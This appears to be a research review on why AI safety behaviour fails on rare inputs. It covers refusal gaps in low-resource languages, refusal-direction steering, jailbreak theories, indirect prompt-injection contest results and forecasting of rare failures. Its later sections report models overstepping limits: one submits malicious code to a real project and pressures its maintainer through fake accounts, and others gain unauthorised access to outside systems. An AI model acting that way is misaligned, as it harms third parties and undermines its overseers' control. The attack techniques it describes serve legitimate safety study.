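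Stevinson and colleagues provide a limited comparison between attacks and other unusual inputs, because they also tested their image classifiers on corrupted images, which are not designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. Shi and colleagues report that robustness to corruption followed accuracy on clean images, while robustness to attack did not. Results from attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how a network handles inputs that are merely unusual.

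Emergent misalignment also differs from the problem of rare inputs because it appeared on eight ordinary test questions, which the models had answered harmlessly before fine-tuning changed their weights. If spillover is the cause, overlap can damage safety behaviour on common inputs too. Minegishi and colleagues did not vary how unusual the questions were, so their results do not show whether spillover affects rare requests more.

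## Refusal in languages with little training data

Comparing refusals across languages is the closest thing to a natural experiment on rarity. Researchers can translate one harmful request into many languages, which keeps its meaning roughly the same while the amount of training text varies. By contrast, a request about a common poison and one about an obscure poison differ in content as well as rarity.

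Languages also differ in their scripts and in how closely they are related to widely used languages, and developers probably include more refusals in common languages during safety training.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations could stop it from refusing harmful requests in English. Wang and colleagues extended the method to 14 languages with PolyRefuse, a set of English prompts translated with Google Translate. For each language, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They chose the refusal direction as described earlier, but excluded candidates whose removal changed the model's other behaviour too much.

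If r̂ is the chosen direction scaled to length one and x is an activation vector, the two interventions are

removing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

adding the direction: x′ = x + αr̂

Here α sets how much of the direction r̂ to add. If r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (3, 2), removal gives (0, 2), and addition with α = 1 gives (4, 2). Adding the direction at one layer is enough to cause refusals, but preventing them requires removing it at every layer.

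The refusal direction derived from English prompts also affected refusal in the other languages. Removing it raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%. Directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had similar effects, so these languages appear to share a refusal mechanism. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

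Ivanova tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. It complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The refusal mechanism therefore still works at least partly in these languages, even though harmful requests trigger it less often than in English.

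Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik were less effective. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, so that direction must capture part of the shared mechanism, although Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

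In the broadest comparison, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ten languages were high-resource, each making up more than 1% of Common Crawl. Seven were medium-resource, at 0.1–1%, and the other six were low-resource. Each language had 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

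| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 / 13.5 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
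| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Gemma was nearly as reliable in Swahili as in the high-resource languages, while Qwen refused less than a quarter of harmful Swahili requests. In Amharic, Qwen answered almost every request and refused slightly more harmless requests than harmful ones. In Yoruba, it refused about 40% of both harmful and harmless requests, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

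Belarusian is an exception in Ivanova's results. It has few resources, but it is closely related to Russian, and the model may use what it learned from Russian text. Tajik is also closely related to a language with more resources, Persian, but Tajik uses Cyrillic instead of Arabic script. The smaller Qwen model refused 67% of harmful Persian requests in the study by Aziz and colleagues, while the larger one refused only 8% in Tajik. The studies used different judges, but the size of the difference suggests that a related language helps less when its script is different.

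### Weaker signal or more noise

In the threshold model described earlier, a weaker signal raises only missed refusals, while more noise raises both missed and false refusals. The average rate of missed refusals rises from 12.1% in high-resource languages to 56.1% in low-resource ones, and the rate of false refusals rises from about 1.1% to 9.8%. Because false refusals also rise, a weaker signal can't explain the whole pattern.

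More noise alone can't explain the missed requests either. In low-resource languages, Qwen missed 71% of harmful requests and Llama missed 67.5%. If noise raises and lowers readings equally often, it can't make a model miss more than half of harmful requests while their average reading stays above the threshold.

The refusal rates give estimates of both changes if the readings follow bell curves and the threshold and average harmless reading are the same in every language. In the estimates below, 1 is the same model's level in high-resource languages.

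| Model and languages | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| All three models, low-resource average | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| Gemma, low-resource average | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| Llama, low-resource average | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, low-resource average | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| Llama, Swahili | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Gemma, Yoruba | 1.05 | 4.1 |

On average, every model has a weaker signal and more noise in low-resource languages, but individual languages can differ considerably from this pattern. Llama's results in Swahili fit a weaker signal with almost no extra noise, while Gemma's in Yoruba fit a signal that is no weaker but has four times the noise.

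Excluding Yoruba lowers the average false refusal rate in low-resource languages from 9.9% to 6.5% but leaves the missed refusal rate unchanged. Grouping languages also makes refusal look noisier than it is if their refusal thresholds differ. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of 12 South Asian languages, also found no single pattern. Some models refused too many harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe output.

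The noise in this calculation includes more than interference. A model that misunderstands some of the words may mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. Both error rates would rise even if its feature directions did not overlap.

The activations provide more direct evidence of a weaker signal. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score prompts in the other languages. In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. The clearest shift was in the scores for harmful prompts, whereas a language feature that lowered every score by the same amount should have affected harmless prompts equally.

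*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a similar result in Sarvam-30B, a model designed for Indian languages. In a middle layer, the directions for harm in English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. However, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations was 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages. The signal was therefore 33–41% weaker in those languages, which is close to the 42% drop implied by the average refusal rates in the table, although the models and languages differ.

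### Whether the model recognises the harm

Wang and colleagues attribute missed refusals to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the models' activations. When plotted, the two groups were clearly separated in English but overlapped more in other languages. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the groups. Shifting activations from the average for refused harmful prompts towards the average for answered ones made the models answer 20–70% of the requests they had refused. The reverse shift made them refuse almost all the harmful requests they had answered.

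They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt is to its own group and to the other group. If a prompt is on average 3 units from its own group and 4 from the other, its score is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. A higher average score across prompts means the groups are more clearly separated.

The scores do not fully support their explanation. In Llama, Yoruba had a higher score than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score was higher because its harmful prompts formed a compact group. Ivanova's results fit the original explanation better, with the score falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, while compliance mostly rose.

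A model's activations can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even when the silhouette score is low, because the score reflects every difference between prompts. Suppose activations within each group vary equally in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages differ by 6 along one of those directions. The silhouette score is only about 0.08, but a readout along that direction separates the groups almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999.

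Aziz and colleagues tested such a readout, using a direction from high-resource languages. Its AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, even where the model refused few harmful requests. A complete absence of information about harm therefore can't generally explain the failures. But the result doesn't fully support their title, "Action Failures, Not Representation Failures". If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means that a threshold with equal error rates would misclassify 23% of harmful and 23% of harmless prompts. In a language at that level, the model would have a problem representing harm as well as a problem acting on that representation.

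Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) got different results in *Minionese*, which tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages. They divided the languages into four tiers, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. With ordinary translations, Llama complied with about 8% of harmful requests in Tier 1, but 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba.

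For each language and layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads harmfulness from the activations. The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3, but close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers. The gap between recognising harm and refusing was clearest in Swahili, which the researchers placed in Tier 3. The probes could detect harm in Swahili prompts, yet Qwen complied with 96% of the harmful requests and Aya with 95%.

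The two studies report conflicting results for Yoruba, even though both tested Llama and Qwen. One possible reason is their choice of harmless prompts. PolyRefuse takes these from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so its harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording. A model might separate them by topic alone, such as bombs versus recipes. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless version of nearly the same sentence, for example by replacing encouragement of violence with encouragement of peace. A probe for their prompts has to detect the few words that make the request harmful.

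Aziz and colleagues measured harmfulness at one middle layer of each model, while Ifebi and colleagues found the sharpest loss in the late layers. A model could detect harm in Yoruba in its middle layers and lose that information later. Testing the matched pairs at every layer with the direction from high-resource languages would help separate these explanations.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the space their probes used for harm in English and the space they used in each of the other languages, which was 40–65 degrees in Tier 1 and 85–90 degrees in Tier 4. These angles may exaggerate how separately models represent harm in low-resource languages. The probes were trained on at most 770 prompts per language, in a space with thousands of dimensions, so many different directions could separate the prompts equally well. Kompella and Mahajan used differences between averages,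 which are less sensitive to this problem, and found that the harm directions nearly coincided, although they tested different languages.

A model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. In Sarvam-30B, the change in activations during refusal was almost at right angles to the direction for harm. The refusal developed mainly in late layers, while the model was generating its reply. Adding the harm direction at every step of generation restored 65% of missed refusals and caused only 4% of harmless requests to fail. Adding a random direction of the same size restored about 13%, so most of the effect came from strengthening the harm signal.

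Kompella and Mahajan found that the harm signal was weaker in every Indian language they tested, and that strengthening it restored most refusals. They conclude that the safety gap is not a failure of detection, but it may be more accurate to say that the model detects harm too weakly for the later layers to act on it reliably.

### Repairing refusals with a few examples

If the main problem is a weaker or shifted signal, adjusting how the model uses it should help. Aziz and colleagues first changed only the threshold their own classifier used to label prompts harmful or harmless. Setting it with one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language often improved the classification, even though the direction came entirely from high-resource languages. This suggests that much of the shift is common to all prompts in a language, because a new threshold can correct a shared shift but not random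 noise.

They then built a repair, which they call a few-shot latent gate, in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and find ten directions that together capture most of what they have in common.
2. Train a simple classifier on prompts' positions along those ten directions, using the high-resource data and 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
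3. If the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, add the combined harmfulness direction to the model's activations.
4. If it labels the prompt harmless, remove that direction.

The model's weights stay the same. In the six low-resource languages, average refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Selectivity, the difference between the two, rose from 34.0 to 54.5 percentage points. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached selectivities of only 33.6 and 6.8 points with the same data. CAST was thus no more selective than the unsteered models, and AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of harmless requests.

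The gate used information about harm that the models' own refusal decisions had missed, so it did more than make the models cautious. In the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold enough to refuse 67.2% of harmful requests would also have raised false refusals to about 25%. The actual rate with the gate was half that.

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. The gate lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 without them and raised it to 41.5 with them. Even without any low-resource examples, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 for Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 for Gemma.

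The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful prompt harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and the gate added the direction. Amharic was the worst case. The classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts, but for 52% of all harmful prompts, Qwen failed to refuse even with the direction added. Strengthening the refusal signal is not enough there. The model may lack a reliable connection from harm to refusal in Amharic, or it may produce text too garbled to count as a refusal.

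Aziz and colleagues also report that the repair did not reduce accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. This is weak evidence that the repair does no damage, because the models scored only 23–35% before it, on questions where guessing gives 25%. The low scores also make the refusal results harder to interpret, since models that understand so little of a language may fail to refuse because they cannot follow the request.

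### Translation, tokens and judges

Tests in Somali show how much poor comprehension can affect the results. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, with translations checked by a native speaker. The models included compressed versions of the three that Aziz and colleagues used. Another language model sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and unclear replies, which were mostly incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

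| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful answer in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Llama failed to refuse 93 Somali requests but gave a harmful answer to only 12. The four models gave 30 harmful answers in total, but only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. Only 6% of Llama's replies to harmless Somali prompts were on topic, and none of Qwen's were.

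The judge that Aziz and colleagues used would count garbled replies as missed refusals, so some of the 56% of missed refusals in low-resource languages may be nonsense rather than harmful help. Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent replies and report that nearly all passed. But their filter checked only the language, character encoding and length, so it would pass fluent text that did not answer the request.

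Judges also disagree about readable replies. GPT-4o-mini, the main judge in the study by Aziz and colleagues, classified 50.5% of Llama's replies to harmful Korean requests as refusals. PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, classified 95.6% of the same replies as refusals. Wang and colleagues, who translated Llama's replies into English before scoring them, got 70.8%. At least part of the apparent gap between English and Korean therefore depends on which judge is used.

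The false refusal rate is just as uncertain, and the comparison between signal and noise depends on it. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 replies in low-resource languages by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini had mislabelled 6.8% of non-refusals as refusals. If it made this mistake equally often on harmful and harmless requests, the true false refusal rate would be about 4% instead of 9.8%, and the estimated increase in noise would be about 30% instead of 80%. But false refusals were more common under another classifier, Qwen3Guard. In the four low-resource languages it covered, Qwen's average false refusal rate was 21%, compared with 9% under GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for a weaker signal is therefore firmer than the evidence for more noise, since missed refusals are common in low-resource languages under both classifiers.

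Poor translation could also weaken the signal by making a harmful request vague. Aziz and colleagues translated prompts back into English and measured how similar they were to the originals. For harmful prompts, similarity was 95 out of 100 for German and 88 to 94 for the low-resource languages. Among the low-resource languages, translation quality did not predict refusal well. Khmer had the lowest similarity, yet Gemma refused more harmful requests in Khmer than in Sinhala, which had the highest.

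Back-translation can miss unnatural wording and changes in how harmful a request sounds to native speakers. Aziz and colleagues therefore also tested the repair on IndoSafety, a set of prompts written or edited by native speakers in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. The repair raised refusal of harmful prompts from 6–16% to 60–89%, so its benefits extend beyond machine translations.

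Tokenisation, how a model divides text into tokens, could also weaken the signal. Models usually learn their tokens from text dominated by common languages, so they tend to split words in rare languages into more pieces, each with less meaning. The network then has to combine more tokens before it can recognise a harmful phrase. This might help explain why Tajik fares so much worse than Persian. But script alone does not explain the results, because Qwen refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, than in Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala, which have their own scripts. Comparing translations with similar numbers of tokens would be a better test.

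### Larger and newer models

The gap persists in some models with 30 billion parameters. Kompella and Mahajan found that Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. There is little public evidence on how the strongest current models behave in the languages where smaller models fail most.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports combined results for requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, the model avoided helping with 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions used on Claude.ai, it avoided helping with 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones.

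All seven languages are high- or medium-resource by the Common Crawl measure, and even the small open models were fairly reliable in such languages. The system card also gives only combined figures, which could hide poor performance in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, a score of 80% in one and 97.1% in the other six would give the same average of 94.7%. *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same seven languages, which suggests that such a gap is unlikely.

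Independent tests have covered rarer languages, but mostly with older or smaller models. In late 2023, Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into low-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave unsafe replies to none of 75 harmful requests in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper counted unsafe content instead of missing refusals, which probably explains much of the difference from other Llama results, so this is not clear evidence that safety has improved since 2023.

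Faruna tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in West African languages and found a gap in refusal rates large enough to matter in practice. The test had only 14 prompts, so a single reply changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points, and the African-language versions framed the requests differently. The model is also an older one, so the result doesn't show how today's leading models respond in Yoruba.

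## What red-teaming and forecasting show about rare failures

Red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, make harmful requests unusual by translating them, encoding them, disguising them or burying them in other text. If safety behaviour fails mainly on rare inputs, these attacks should succeed more often than attacks in ordinary English.

### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why attacks on safety-trained models succeed. The first, which they called mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and codes than the model learns from the huge dataset used in the first stage of training. The model can therefore handle requests in languages, formats or codes that its safety training doesn't reach.

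Their second reason, competing objectives, doesn't require an unusual input. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a request in plain English so that refusing it conflicts with one of the first two goals.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks of both kinds and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the best models at the time. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming. Each explanation led to several working attacks, so even in 2023 putting a request in an unusual form was only one way to get past a model's safety training.

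Neither explanation involves interference. Wei and colleagues warned that mismatched generalisation could make larger models more vulnerable, because they understand more kinds of input that safety training leaves out. Interference, by contrast, should shrink as a network gains dimensions, unless it also stores more features.

Researchers still use the distinction. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by considering which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it to combinations of attacks, and proposes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training never covered the combination. This resembles the prediction about rare combinations of common features, but it attributes the failure to missing training rather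 than to overlap between features.

### Success rates in public competitions

Large public contests provide the most data on which attacks work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sponsored by groups including AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Participants attacked agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a web page. An attack generally counted as successful if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed this in its reply to the user.

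The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 categories. The table lists eight of these categories.

| Category | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded or obfuscated text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Multilingual text | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Words given new meanings | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Rewards or threats | 6,575 | 4.0% |
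| Claimed justification | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claimed urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |

The first three categories change the form or meaning of the text, and the other five mostly use ordinary persuasion. The unusual forms had no general advantage. Encoded text did about as well as claiming that the action was justified, and multilingual text did worse than average.

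Some attack categories are hard to classify as common or unusual. The most successful category, with a 4.3% success rate, imitated the model's own reasoning, which few real emails contain. An attack in plain English can also combine features that rarely occur together, since a routine product review seldom includes an order to open someone's garage door. The contest is therefore evidence against the idea that attacks work because their surface form is strange, but it is weaker evidence about unusual combinations of features.

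The comparison is also rough because participants chose their own attacks and targets. An attempt used about four categories on average, so the same success can count in several rows. The multilingual figure is based on only about 29 successes. Participants may have turned to encoding after simpler attacks failed, which would make encoding look less effective than it is. Sending the same request to the same model in several forms is a better test. The comparisons across languages did this and showed large gaps in small open models.

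In this contest, attack success varied much more between models than between categories of attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference, while the most successful category of attack worked less than three times as often as the least successful. Both models are now about a year old or more. Most models ran without the extended reasoning that current agents often use, and attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their instructions. The rates are useful for comparisons, but they don't show how often such attacks succeed in practice.

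One result does fit the explanation that safety training covers some inputs better than others. Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts against coding agents, 3.13% against agents that operate a computer screen and 4.82% against agents that use other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding tasks, which they based on real transcripts, may have been more similar to the models' safety training data. They could not check this because they did not have that data.

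Successful attacks also transferred between models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. This suggests that many models share a weakness, which the researchers think lies in how models follow instructions. If accidental overlaps between features were responsible, we would expect less transfer between separately trained models. But overlaps that come from patterns in the data could still recur across models, as they did in the toy networks.

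In an earlier and larger contest, the source of an instruction mattered more than its form did in this one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The average success rate was 5.7% when attackers addressed the model directly and 27.1% when they placed instructions in third-party data. For prohibited actions, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. Agents routinely read third-party data. The difficulty is deciding whose instructions to follow, and a model can get that wrong even when it reads every word correctly.

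### An incident in an unusual setting

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also configured the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution.

In the most serious run, the model tried to find another way in. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

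The task allowed the model to attack simulated targets, and real people were also within reach. This combination made the input rare, and safety training may seldom cover it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model had simply failed to realise that the maintainer was real. When the history of a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can process, the system replaces it with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly whether an attack would be in scope and would harm a real person.

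With about four additions, the model's answers were right more often than not, but its behaviour did not improve. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. "Continuing" includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

The attacks don't appear to come from failed recognition. If interference had hidden the fact that the maintainer was real, repeating that fact in different ways should have strengthened the signal and reduced the attacks. The extra information did reach the model, since it corrected the model's answers to direct questions, but the attack rate didn't visibly change. The explicit ban cut attacks from 25 of 25 runs to three, so the model could usually stop when told to.

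When the researchers asked the model whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in its replies, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of replies, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have. Random interference between features should cause errors in both directions. A constant shift could push them all one way, but that direction would have to coincide with the conclusion that let the model carry on with its task.

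Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish a task, which resembles competing objectives. They also suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which resembles mismatched generalisation. They could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

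Their evidence comes from the model's written reasoning and answers, not from its activations. When the model is asked directly about harm, harm is the main subject of the input, but it may be only a small part of the input after hours of work on a hacking task. Across the models they tested, only 11–57% of the runs in which the model attacked included any mention of real-world harm in the written reasoning. The harm signal in the activations could therefore have been weak when the model attacked, even though the model could recognise the harm when asked. Measuring that signal at both moments would help settle this.

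Other models showed a similar mismatch, but it depended on the question. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also said yes in circumstances where they often attacked. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

The failure was also common once a model was in this kind of setting. In 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret too, because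 its output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

### What a clean test rules out

Developers usually look for failures by running a fixed set of tests, which can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one query in a million on average. A set of 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of finding no failures. If users then sent a billion queries, the model would fail on about 1,000 of them.

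Passing 10,000 tests without a failure is strong evidence only against failure rates above roughly three in 10,000. A model with a failure rate just below that would fail about 300,000 times in a billion queries. If the failure rate were one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

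In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of each test by estimating the chance that a query produces a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A model's output is partly random, so the same query might produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once, giving an elicitation probability of 0.001. A single test would almost certainly find no harmful answer from a query at 0.001 or one at 0.000001, but the first is a thousand times more likely to produce one.

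Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful reply.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
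4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the one that produces a straight line here. The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

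Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is ⅔. The later rows of this table apply the same factor again.

| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
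| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. But a million queries are forecast to include one that gets a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time. Anyone who sent that query ten times would have roughly an even chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, this figure was 72%. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

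Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method also works for failures that don't involve an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how often a system prompt would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer were typically within a factor of about ten, even when no prompt in the test sample had done so.

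Many small risks can also add up without any query being especially dangerous. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and each query gets one reply, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, the chance is 63%.

These forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, for example from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but checking it by brute force would take too many queries to be practical.

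### Failures concentrated in rare contexts

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, not the kind. But attackers adapt to the model, and users find new uses for it. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the success rate on a selected set of attacks approached 100% for most models within ten queries, which could not have been predicted from a sample of ordinary traffic.

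Even when the distributions match, the test may be too small to include the context where failures occur. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a certain kind, perhaps in one low-resource language, and the model fails on 10% of these queries and on no others. The average failure rate is again one in a million, and a billion queries again contain about 1,000 failures. But the failures are all in 10,000 of those queries, which may come from a small group of people.

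A random test of 10,000 queries would have only about a 10% chance of including one of these requests. If it included none, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted through them could badly underestimate the risk. A tester who knew to try such requests would find about ten failures in 100 attempts. The average barely reflects this high failure rate because it weights each context by its share of the traffic, just as training gave little weight to errors on a rare feature.

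Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online.

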